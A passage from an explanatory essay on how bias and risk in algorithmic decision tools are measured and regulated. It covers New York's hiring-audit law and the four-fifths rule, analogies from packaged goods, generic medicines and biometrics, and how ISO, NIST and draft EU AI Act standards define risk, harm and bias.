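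The median has problems too. It doesn't show who would be interviewed if an employer sees only the top 5%. Two groups of 500 could each have 250 people above the median while the 50 highest scorers all came from one group. The published ratio would be 1, but nobody in the other group would get an interview. If more than half the applicants receive the top score, nobody is above the median and the ratio is undefined. Using the employer's own cut-off score would avoid both problems, but a vendor with many clients may find that they use different cut-offs.

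An employer may also be able to rely on an audit that pools several employers' data. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data, including data for different positions, and recommend a separate calculation for each position. The example of the two jobs shows how much merging positions could change the result.

Galdón-Clavell thinks an audit under the law would have cleared the Barcelona system. That is partly unfair, because the law covers who moves forward as well as who gets hired, and the overall shortlisting gap would have appeared in the summary. But the law would not have required a breakdown by salary, hours or age.

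It is hard to know how many employers comply. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audit reports from only 5%, or about 20. Galdón-Clavell describes all 391 as covered by the law, but employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is in scope. A missing report may therefore mean the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or believes its tool does not count. Galdón-Clavell also cites a figure of 96% for posted audits with ratios above 0.8. No whole number of reports out of about 20 gives 96%, so the figure probably counts individual ratios rather than reports. A later study of 116 public audits called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

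Enforcement has been light. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. If employers with poor results can decide that the law does not apply to them, the published ratios will look better than the true ones.

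### Packaged goods

Other fields have had limits on averages for decades, and some have added protection for individuals. Under European rules for packaged goods, a packer of 500-gram bags of rice has to meet three conditions:

- The average bag in a batch holds at least 500 grams.
- No more than about one bag in 40 falls short by over 15 grams, the tolerance for that size.
- No bag falls short by over 30 grams.

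American rules similarly combine a limit on the average with a maximum allowable variation for single packages. If the limit on the average were the only condition, a packer could fill half the bags with 540 grams and half with 460. That limit protects shoppers as a whole and honest competitors, while the other two conditions protect individual shoppers from light bags.

A hospital's standard of this kind for delays in care might require an average delay of no more than two days, with at most one patient in 40 waiting over ten days and none over 20. The second and third conditions require a loss that can vary in size, such as the length of a delay. If the hospital records only whether the tool missed a patient, every miss counts as equally bad, and a limit on each patient's loss would either allow all misses or forbid them all.

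Light bags reach shoppers more or less at random, whereas an algorithm's errors often fall on particular kinds of people. One in 40 of the 2,500 people in need is about 62 people, and all of them could belong to group B, where they would make up 12% of that group's people in need. An allowance for individual failures therefore also needs a limit on how many can fall in one group. Enforcement is harder too, because an inspector can weigh any bag but may never find out about a patient whose care came late.

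### Generic medicines

Before a company can sell a generic medicine, it usually has to show that the body absorbs it to the same extent as the original. In a typical trial, a few dozen volunteers take each product at different times, and researchers measure the concentration of the drug in their blood. They then compare geometric means, which are averages taken on a logarithmic scale. *Average bioequivalence* requires the whole 90% confidence interval for

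geometric mean for the generic ÷ geometric mean for the original

to lie between 80% and 125%. The limits are symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, since 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

The lower limit is the same four-fifths as in hiring, but the burden of proof is reversed, as in the equivalence tests that came from this field. For the small employer that recommended 12 of 30 Black applicants and 18 of 30 White ones, the 90% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.43 to 1.04. The two-part hiring test finds no adverse impact in these results, but a drug regulator would refuse approval. Even if the employer recommended 58% of each group, making the measured ratio exactly 1, it would need at least 79 applicants from each group to pass the regulator's test.

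This design would transfer easily to comparing selection rates, and it would stop employers from benefiting from small samples. It would still require a choice between counting successes and counting failures. For the hospital's tool, the interval for the ratio of people found, B to A, is 0.86 to 0.92, which passes, but the interval for the ratio of people missed is 1.66 to 2.40, which fails.

Average bioequivalence is also a standard based on a mean, so opposite differences between patients can cancel out. If half of patients absorbed twice as much from the generic as from the original and the rest absorbed half as much, the ratio of geometric means would be 1. The generic would pass a large enough trial, although switching could be dangerous for every patient.

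In the 1990s, statisticians proposed *individual bioequivalence* to deal with this. On the logarithmic scale, one version requires

[(μ<sub>T</sub> − μ<sub>R</sub>)² + σ<sub>D</sub>² + σ<sub>T</sub>² − σ<sub>R</sub>²] ÷ σ<sub>R</sub>² ≤ θ.

Here μ<sub>T</sub> and μ<sub>R</sub> are the means for the new and original products, σ<sub>T</sub>² and σ<sub>R</sub>² measure how much the same person's absorption varies from dose to dose, and θ is a limit set by the regulator. The important added term, σ<sub>D</sub>², measures how much the difference between the products varies from person to person. It is large in the example above, so the generic would fail.

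The US Food and Drug Administration allowed this approach in 2001 but returned to recommending the average in 2003. Volunteers had to take at least one product more than once, which made the trials more demanding, and there was little evidence that large individual differences were common. Under the formula, a generic with less variation between doses also has a smaller σ<sub>T</sub>², which can make up for a larger difference in means, and this trade-off is hard to defend.

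This kind of comparison is much easier for software. A hospital can run the old and new versions of a tool on the same records and see whose decisions change, as Bommasani and colleagues ran the same applicants through hundreds of models. The update described at the start lowered the overall miss rate but raised misses in group B from 100 to 150, so the new version would miss at least 50 people in B whom the old one would have found. A rule could limit the number of such people in each group. The rule would cover only decisions, because the hospital would still not know how each person would have fared under the other version.

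### Biometric systems

Face recognition software can wrongly accept two different people as the same person. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people in which this happens. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2019 that for many algorithms this rate varied between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. To summarise such differences, NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 use a comparison of the worst group with the geometric mean of all the groups:

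highest group rate ÷ (*r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub> × … × *r*<sub>k</sub>)<sup>1/k</sup>.

Suppose seven groups have a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and an eighth has a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times as high. Dividing the eighth group's rate by the ordinary mean of all eight rates gives only 7.5, because that group supplies most of the mean. Dividing by the geometric mean gives 56. With *k* groups, the ratio to the ordinary mean cannot exceed *k*, however high the worst group's rate is.

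Each group counts once in this formula, whatever its size, so a large group with good results cannot outweigh a small one. That would clearly improve on the hospital's overall miss rate, which allowed the tool to miss everyone in a small enough group. But like the four-fifths rule, the formula requires someone to list the groups, and it doesn't measure differences within them. The highest measured rate also tends to be too high when groups are small. If the tester observes no errors in one group, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio is undefined.

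The ratio also does not depend on the overall level of error. For the hospital's tool, with miss rates of 10% and 20%, the geometric mean is about 14.1% and the ratio is 1.41. If both miss rates doubled, the ratio would stay the same. If the hospital halved group A's rate and left B's at 20%, the ratio would rise to 2, although nobody would be worse off. A hospital that adopted this measure would need a separate ceiling on each group's miss rate, because otherwise it could meet its limit on the ratio by giving group A worse care.

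## How standards bodies define risk, harm and bias

Most AI systems have no product-specific limit like those for bags of rice and generic medicines. Legislators have instead imposed general duties, such as keeping risk acceptable, and left much of the detail to standards bodies. How those bodies define risk, harm and bias therefore affects what a company has to measure before it sells a tool like the hospital's.

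### What a standard does in law

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed rules or guidelines for a product or process. Following a standard is normally voluntary. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Parts labelled *normative* contain requirements, while parts labelled *informative* only give guidance.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together, through committees of national standards bodies. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes its own. The US agency NIST publishes an AI framework that is voluntary guidance rather than a standard. In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021.

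A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of an EU law. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply of February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission requests a standard. It did so for AI in 2023 and amended the request in 2025.
2. Experts on the committee write a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
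3. The Commission checks whether the finished text covers the law's requirements.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

If a company follows a cited standard, authorities presume that it meets the matching requirements of the law. This is called a *presumption of conformity*. Companies may use other methods, but they then have more to prove. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), a draft of the first standard for the AI Act, would require them to document those methods and supply evidence that the methods meet each requirement. Private organisations write harmonised standards, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that the standards "form part of EU law", as the European Ombudsman pointed out when opening an inquiry into how the Commission oversees them.

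### Four definitions of risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for people who write safety standards, and the AI Act define risk in almost the same words. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations, defines it differently.

| Document | Definition of risk | Must users multiply probability by severity? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm | No |
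| EU AI Act | Combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm | No |
| ISO 31000 | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | No |
| NIST AI framework | Composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences | No, but the product would qualify |

None of the definitions requires multiplying probability by severity, which gives expected harm. A "combination" could also mean reporting the two figures side by side, or setting a rule that no patient may face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death.

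NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI framework, comes closest to requiring a single number. It describes risk as "a function of" the magnitude of harm and its likelihood. One such function multiplies the likelihood by the magnitude, and another multiplies the likelihood by the square of the magnitude. A certain loss of one day and a 1% chance of losing 100 days both score 1 under the first function, but under the second the certain loss scores 1 and the rare one scores 100. A company could use either function and remain within NIST's definition.

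A note to the definition of severity in the European quality-management draft states that the definition "does not imply numerical measure". A supplier may therefore describe a harm as "serious" without putting a number on it, in which case the harm's probability cannot be multiplied by its severity.

The definitions thus allow a supplier to report expected harm, the average of the worst 1% of losses, or the worst group's mean, but do not require any of these.

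ISO 31000 and Guide 51 can differ on whether a risk exists. The notes in ISO 31000 describe an effect as a good or bad deviation from what is expected. If every patient is certain to lose one day of health because of a tool, the loss is hard to call a risk in this sense, because nothing about the outcome is uncertain. Under Guide 51, the loss is a harm with a probability of 1.

The objectives in ISO 31000 are also the organisation's own. If the hospital's only objective is to keep the overall miss rate below 15%, a miss rate of 20% in group B does not threaten that objective. The risk to group B counts if the hospital adopts equal care as an objective, but the definition does not require it to. NIST includes harm to individuals, communities and the environment, but it defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". The hospital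 therefore decides how much risk to tolerate, even though its patients bear most of it.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Many organisations combine probability and severity with a *risk matrix*. They divide each into a few numbered bands, then multiply the two band numbers to get a score. In this invented example, severity is the number of days of good health a patient loses.

| Probability per patient | Minor: 0.1 to 1 day | Moderate: 1 to 10 days | Serious: 10 to 100 days | Critical: 100 to 1,000 days |
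|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely: 10% to 100% | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Possible: 1% to 10% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Unlikely: 0.1% to 1% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Rare: 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose the hospital's tool creates two hazards. It may delay an appointment, with a 9% chance that the patient loses 9 days, or it may lead to a needless procedure, with a 1.1% chance that the patient loses 11 days.

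| Hazard | Matrix score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed appointment | 6 | 0.81 days |
| Needless procedure | 9 | 0.12 days |

The matrix ranks the needless procedure first, although the delayed appointment has nearly seven times the expected harm. Giving severe harms extra weight would not justify this ranking, because 11 days is only slightly worse than 9.

The order can reverse because each cell covers a wide range of expected harm. The "possible, moderate" cell runs from 0.01 days to 1 day, and the "possible, serious" cell from 0.1 to 10 days. These ranges overlap, so a hazard in the lower-scoring cell can have the higher expected harm.

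Multiplying the band numbers adds another distortion. Each band is ten times the size of the one before, so moving up one band on either scale multiplies expected harm by ten. Adding the two numbers would reflect this. At the logarithmic midpoints of their bands, a rare critical harm and an unlikely serious one both have an expected harm of 0.1 days, but the first scores 4 and the second 6. This matrix therefore underweights rare disasters, which is the opposite of what most critics of averages want.

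Scores of this kind can also mislead a supplier about what to fix. Cutting the harm from the needless procedure from 11 days to 9 would lower its score from 9 to 6 and save about 0.02 days per patient. Halving the chance of a delayed appointment would save 0.4 days per patient but leave its score unchanged. A supplier could also improve its scores without reducing the risk. A 2% chance of serious harm scores 9, but if the supplier lists it as three separate causes with a chance of about 0.67% each, every entry scores 6.

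One alternative is to keep the bands without using numerical scores. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) takes this approach in its ethics advice to EU-funded researchers, which is not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right and bans averaging across rights. This ban is valuable because it stops a system's good record on privacy from cancelling out discrimination. But cells still overlap because the bands are wide, so anyone who uses the levels to decide which problem to tackle first can still get the order wrong.

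### Acceptable risk without a number

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk, called the *residual risk*, is acceptable, but it gives no figure for what is acceptable. (A provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses it.) The European standard that will explain how to comply, prEN 18228, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's committee JTC 21 released it for comment as *AI Risk Management* (2026).

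The draft adapts methods from product safety. The provider identifies the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm from each, and compares the results with its criteria for acceptable risk. It then controls the risks that don't meet those criteria, tests the system, and judges both each residual risk and the *overall residual risk*. Judging the overall risk helps prevent a provider from making a hazard look acceptable by dividing it into smaller ones, provided that someone combines their risks again. After the system goes on sale, the provider keeps collecting information about it.

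Providers must set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two suppliers of the hospital's tool could therefore set different criteria. One might decide in advance that the tool may miss up to 15% of all the people in need, and the other that it may miss up to 15% of those in each group. Both criteria are objective in that any two inspectors with the same records would reach the same verdict, but the tool passes the first and fails the second.

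The draft defines objective evidence as data that support "the existence or verity of something". Such evidence can establish that the tool misses 20% of the people in need in group B, but not that 20% is acceptable, because that depends on what the missed care is worth and who goes without it. Guide 51 makes the role of values more explicit by defining tolerable risk by reference to the current values of society, which a provider can only try to infer.

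The draft also tells providers to take account of the *generally acknowledged state of the art*, which is what people in the field currently accept as good practice. This could make a provider's criteria stricter over time. If competing tools miss 8% of people in need, a provider would struggle to defend a limit of 15%. But the comparison helps group B only if competitors publish miss rates by group, and it won't help if every tool fails that group, because the state of the art will then include the same failure.

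*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes linking acceptable risk to ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from safety regulation. Under ALARP, a supplier that has met a limit must still reduce risk further if the reduction is worth its cost. The hospital's supplier would have to explain why it had stopped at a 20% miss rate for group B when it had achieved 10% for group A. If a few months of extra data collection could close the gap, the supplier would have to do it. This is more demanding than a fixed limit, but someone must still decide how much it is reasonable to spend to prevent one missed diagnosis.

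### Giving severity to an interference with rights

Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The European quality-management draft adds "interference with the fundamental rights" of a person or group, and notes that harm can be psychological, societal or economic. Its definition comes from an earlier working draft of prEN 18228.

The addition covers some wrongs that leave nobody worse off, such as when a lender discriminates in refusing someone a loan and that person then gets a better one elsewhere. An insulting letter might count as psychological harm. But the definition sets no baseline to compare a bad outcome with, so a provider still has to choose one.

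Severity is much harder to assess for rights than for injuries. Days in hospital can at least serve as a rough unit for injuries, but there is no equivalent unit for discrimination or loss of privacy. The quality-management draft instead lists things to consider:

- the nature and strength of the harm
- the number of people whose rights are at risk
- whether anyone can put the harm right afterwards
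- whether the people at risk include children or others who are disproportionately at risk.

These considerations can conflict. The hospital's tool misses 200 people in group A and 100 in group B. The problem in group A is worse by number, but the people in group B are disproportionately at risk. The draft does not explain how to weigh the number of people against disproportionate risk. Counting people as part of severity also creates a problem when calculating a total. If 100 people each face a harm, and the severity score is already higher because there are 100 of them, multiplying it by the number of people counts them twice.

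The law on rights also differs from a severity scale. Courts usually ask whether an interference with a right has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it, and some rights, such as the ban on torture, allow no justification at all. An assessment based on probability and severity can make any violation look small if it is rare enough. Suppose a bank's algorithm refuses one applicant in 10,000 because of ethnicity. The expected harm averaged over all applicants is tiny, but each such refusal would normally still be unlawful. A provider could set a separate limit of zero for these refusals, which "objective criteria" would allow but do not clearly require.

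The draft standard prEN 18228 has an annex on problems such as how protection varies between rights and how to set criteria for interferences with them. The annex is informative, so it gives providers guidance rather than requirements.

### Bias as a difference in treatment

The technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021) defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups compared with others. This differs from statistical bias, since a model that overestimates readmissions by the same amount in every group is statistically biased but treats everyone alike, while the redlining bank is the reverse case.

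TR 24027's definition is deliberately neutral, so it also covers differences that everybody wants. A tool that puts sick patients ahead of healthy ones, for example, is meant to treat the two groups differently. Standards bodies therefore write about *unwanted* bias, but someone still has to decide which biases are unwanted. In its own specification, Danish Standards openly leaves readers to decide which biases are wanted, unwanted or neutral, and gives no guidance on what is fair.

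The report describes ways to measure bias, including several of the metrics on which ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed, but it does not choose between them. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counts 23 types of bias in the report. They range from statistical bias, listed under data bias, to societal bias, listed under human cognitive biases beside confirmation bias. Listing societal bias there could mislead an auditor, because correcting somebody's mistaken beliefs would not remove the kind of societal bias that Mitchell and colleagues describe, which even perfect data would contain.

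NIST's Special Publication 1270, from 2022, treats systemic bias as a separate category from statistical and computational bias and from human bias. This division suits the hospital tool that predicted spending, where the problem was partly systemic (unequal access to care) and partly human (the choice of cost as the label).

ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), known as TS 12791, covers how to deal with bias throughout a system's life cycle. Its section on inception, the stage before design, covers identifying the people affected, choosing data sources, connecting the work to risk management and setting acceptance criteria. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of standards bodies in the AI Act, stresses that TS 12791 is a technical specification and not a full standard. IEEE 7003-2024, which is a full standard, also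 concentrates on process and calls for developers to keep a "bias profile", a record of their decisions about bias throughout the system's life.

### The European draft on bias

JTC 21 is writing its own standard on bias, prEN 18283. According to the German standards body's entry for the project (DIN, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the standard covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias from the algorithm's design. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", in the context of the AI Act.

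That wording matters when a company accepts a difference that other people object to. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into job adverts on Facebook. In France, the platform showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the adverts did not target either sex. Facebook's owner, Meta, replied that its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested in each advert. Dutch and French regulators found that showing the adverts this way was discrimination. If the provider's specification alone determined which bias was unwanted, Meta could have written one that its system met.

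The draft does not leave the provider quite so free. As Napolitano describes it, the provider has to:

1. identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age
2. choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice
3. fix the tolerance for each metric before testing
4. record all this in a *bias profile*, which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

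The draft acknowledges that a system cannot do well on every metric at once, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. It also requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable, rather than leaving others to prove that it is not. Equivalence testing uses the same burden of proof, so a provider should not be able to pass by testing too few people.

Fixing the tolerance first prevents a supplier from finding a 10-point gap and then deciding that 12 points is acceptable. This safeguard is limited because suppliers usually know roughly how a system performs from developing it, and Napolitano mentions no upper limit on the tolerance. A supplier could run its own trials, write a bias profile that the system will meet, and then run the official test. Requiring suppliers to file the profile with an authority before they train the final model would make this harder.

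The supplier has even more discretion in choosing the metric. With a tolerance of 0.8 to 1.25 for the ratio between groups, the hospital's tool passes if its supplier compares the shares of people found and fails if the supplier compares the shares missed, as it did under the drug regulators' test. The supplier could easily justify either choice in writing. An authority that reads bias profiles should therefore ask what the result would have been under the obvious alternatives.

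The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. This is the most serious gap in the draft, because outcomes are often the only evidence of a badly chosen label. The tool that predicted billed days perfectly would pass any test against the billing records, although it missed a fifth of the people in group B who needed the programme.

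There are good reasons not to require the test before launch. A provider often has no outcome data before a system goes on sale, and the hospital or bank that later collects it may never see what happened to the people it turned away. These reasons are much less persuasive a year later, when the deployer has records and could at least follow up a random sample.

The law behind the draft may be another reason. The quality-management draft treats the bias standard, prEN 18283, as a supporting document for prEN 18284, a standard on dataset quality that refers to it to cover the AI Act's rules on bias in data. If that arrangement survives, the bias standard will have its legal effect mainly through the dataset standard, and tests of what happens to people will remain peripheral.

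### Where the documents stand in December 2026

Only one standard written for the AI Act had reached the Official Journal by December 2026. It covers quality management, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Napolitano. The work is well behind schedule. iTeh Standards' catalogue page *AI Risk Management* gives February 2025 as the deadline for sending prEN 18228 out for comment, but the draft went out in May 2026. The Finnish body SFS (2026) took comments until July, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the end of the German comment period.

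| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Risk and harm in product safety | 2014 edition; the European drafts borrow from it |
| ISO 31000 | Risk to an organisation's objectives | 2018 edition; NIST adapts its definition |
| NIST AI framework | AI risk | Version 1.0 (2023); NIST is revising it |
| NIST SP 1270 | Bias | Guidance, published in 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias | Technical report, published in November 2021 |
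| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treating unwanted bias | Technical specification, published in 2024 |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Bias | Standard, published in January 2025 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | European standard, cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; publication planned for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft; comment period opened in October 2026 |

Rijo reports that deployers' checks under the AI Act begin on 2 December 2027. If prEN 18228 appears on time, companies will have about eight months to apply it before then, minus the time the Commission takes to assess and cite it.

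In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work by letting a standard go straight to publication after a positive vote at the comment stage, without the usual final vote, and by letting small groups finish the drafting. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes the changes in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). They save months but remove a late opportunity to object to a choice that affects people outside the committee.

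### Who decides how much is too much

Under the AI Act, nobody with a public mandate decides how much residual risk is acceptable. The Act requires only that the risk be acceptable, and CEN and CENELEC have drafted a risk standard that sets no acceptable levels. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it cannot interfere in a standard's technical content if the text follows the proper procedure and meets the law's requirements. The company that sells the system therefore decides, and Napolitano points out that it usually also assesses its own compliance.

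The people who write the standards are hard to identify. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21 and for the minutes of one of the committee's working groups. The department responsible replied that it had no document showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. Large companies can afford to send teams of experts, while academics and civil society groups struggle to find the time and money to attend.

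In its defence, the Commission says it watches the process closely. Seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object after citation. These controls can stop a standard that contradicts the AI Act, but they are less likely to stop a provider from setting an overly generous tolerance, because a standard can leave the tolerance open without contradicting the Act.

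On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had already proposed a new regulation on standardisation in general, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). More openness about the committees would show who wrote the rules for choosing a tolerance, but not which tolerances companies choose.

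Those who defend leaving the levels unspecified reply that no single number could fit every use. NIST calls acceptable risk "highly contextual" and so prescribes no tolerance. A 15% miss rate may be adequate for a tool that identifies people due a routine telephone call but not for one that detects heart failure. The right metric also varies by use, and a number set in 2026 could become too lenient as systems improve.

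This is a good argument against one number for all uses, but not for letting each provider choose its own. In Europe, a public authority sets the tolerances for packaged goods, with a different one for each size of package. Drug regulators also set the limits for generic medicines. An authority could similarly fix a metric and a tolerance for a few common high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, and let providers of unusual systems justify their own. Under the AI Act, the Commission could do this by adopting *common specifications*, which are technical rules with much the same legal effect as a cited standard.

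The four-fifths rule is a reason for caution about official numerical limits. It is simple and public, but companies can easily satisfy it by pooling different jobs or counting successes instead of failures. A bad official limit might be worse than a careful private one, because companies that met it would stop looking for bias. An authority that set limits would need to specify the groups, the metric and the unit of analysis as well as the number, and revise them when evidence showed that they failed to protect some people.

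People affected by a system could have more say even without official limits. The quality-management draft suggests that providers consult them about the criteria for acceptable risk, with particular attention to disadvantaged groups, but only in an informative annex, which is not binding. Requiring this consultation would give patients in group B a chance to object to a limit on the overall miss rate before the hospital bought the tool. Publishing bias profiles would also help. Napolitano writes that, at present, only the provider and the authorities would see them. A list of the groups tested, the metrics used and the gaps the provider considers acceptable would reveal very little about how the model works, which the provider may have good reason to keep secret.

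Meeting a standard does not protect a company from every legal claim. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for Europe's equality bodies, includes a section on whether standards will decide when AI is too biased. Standards cannot legally decide this alone, because meeting them creates a presumption of conformity only with the AI Act. A system could stay within its own tolerance for bias and still break equality law. The Dutch and French regulators ruled against Facebook without any technical standard on bias to apply. But the regulators acted only after Global Witness had run its own adverts and counted who saw them. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool has no comparable way to find out how it treats other people.
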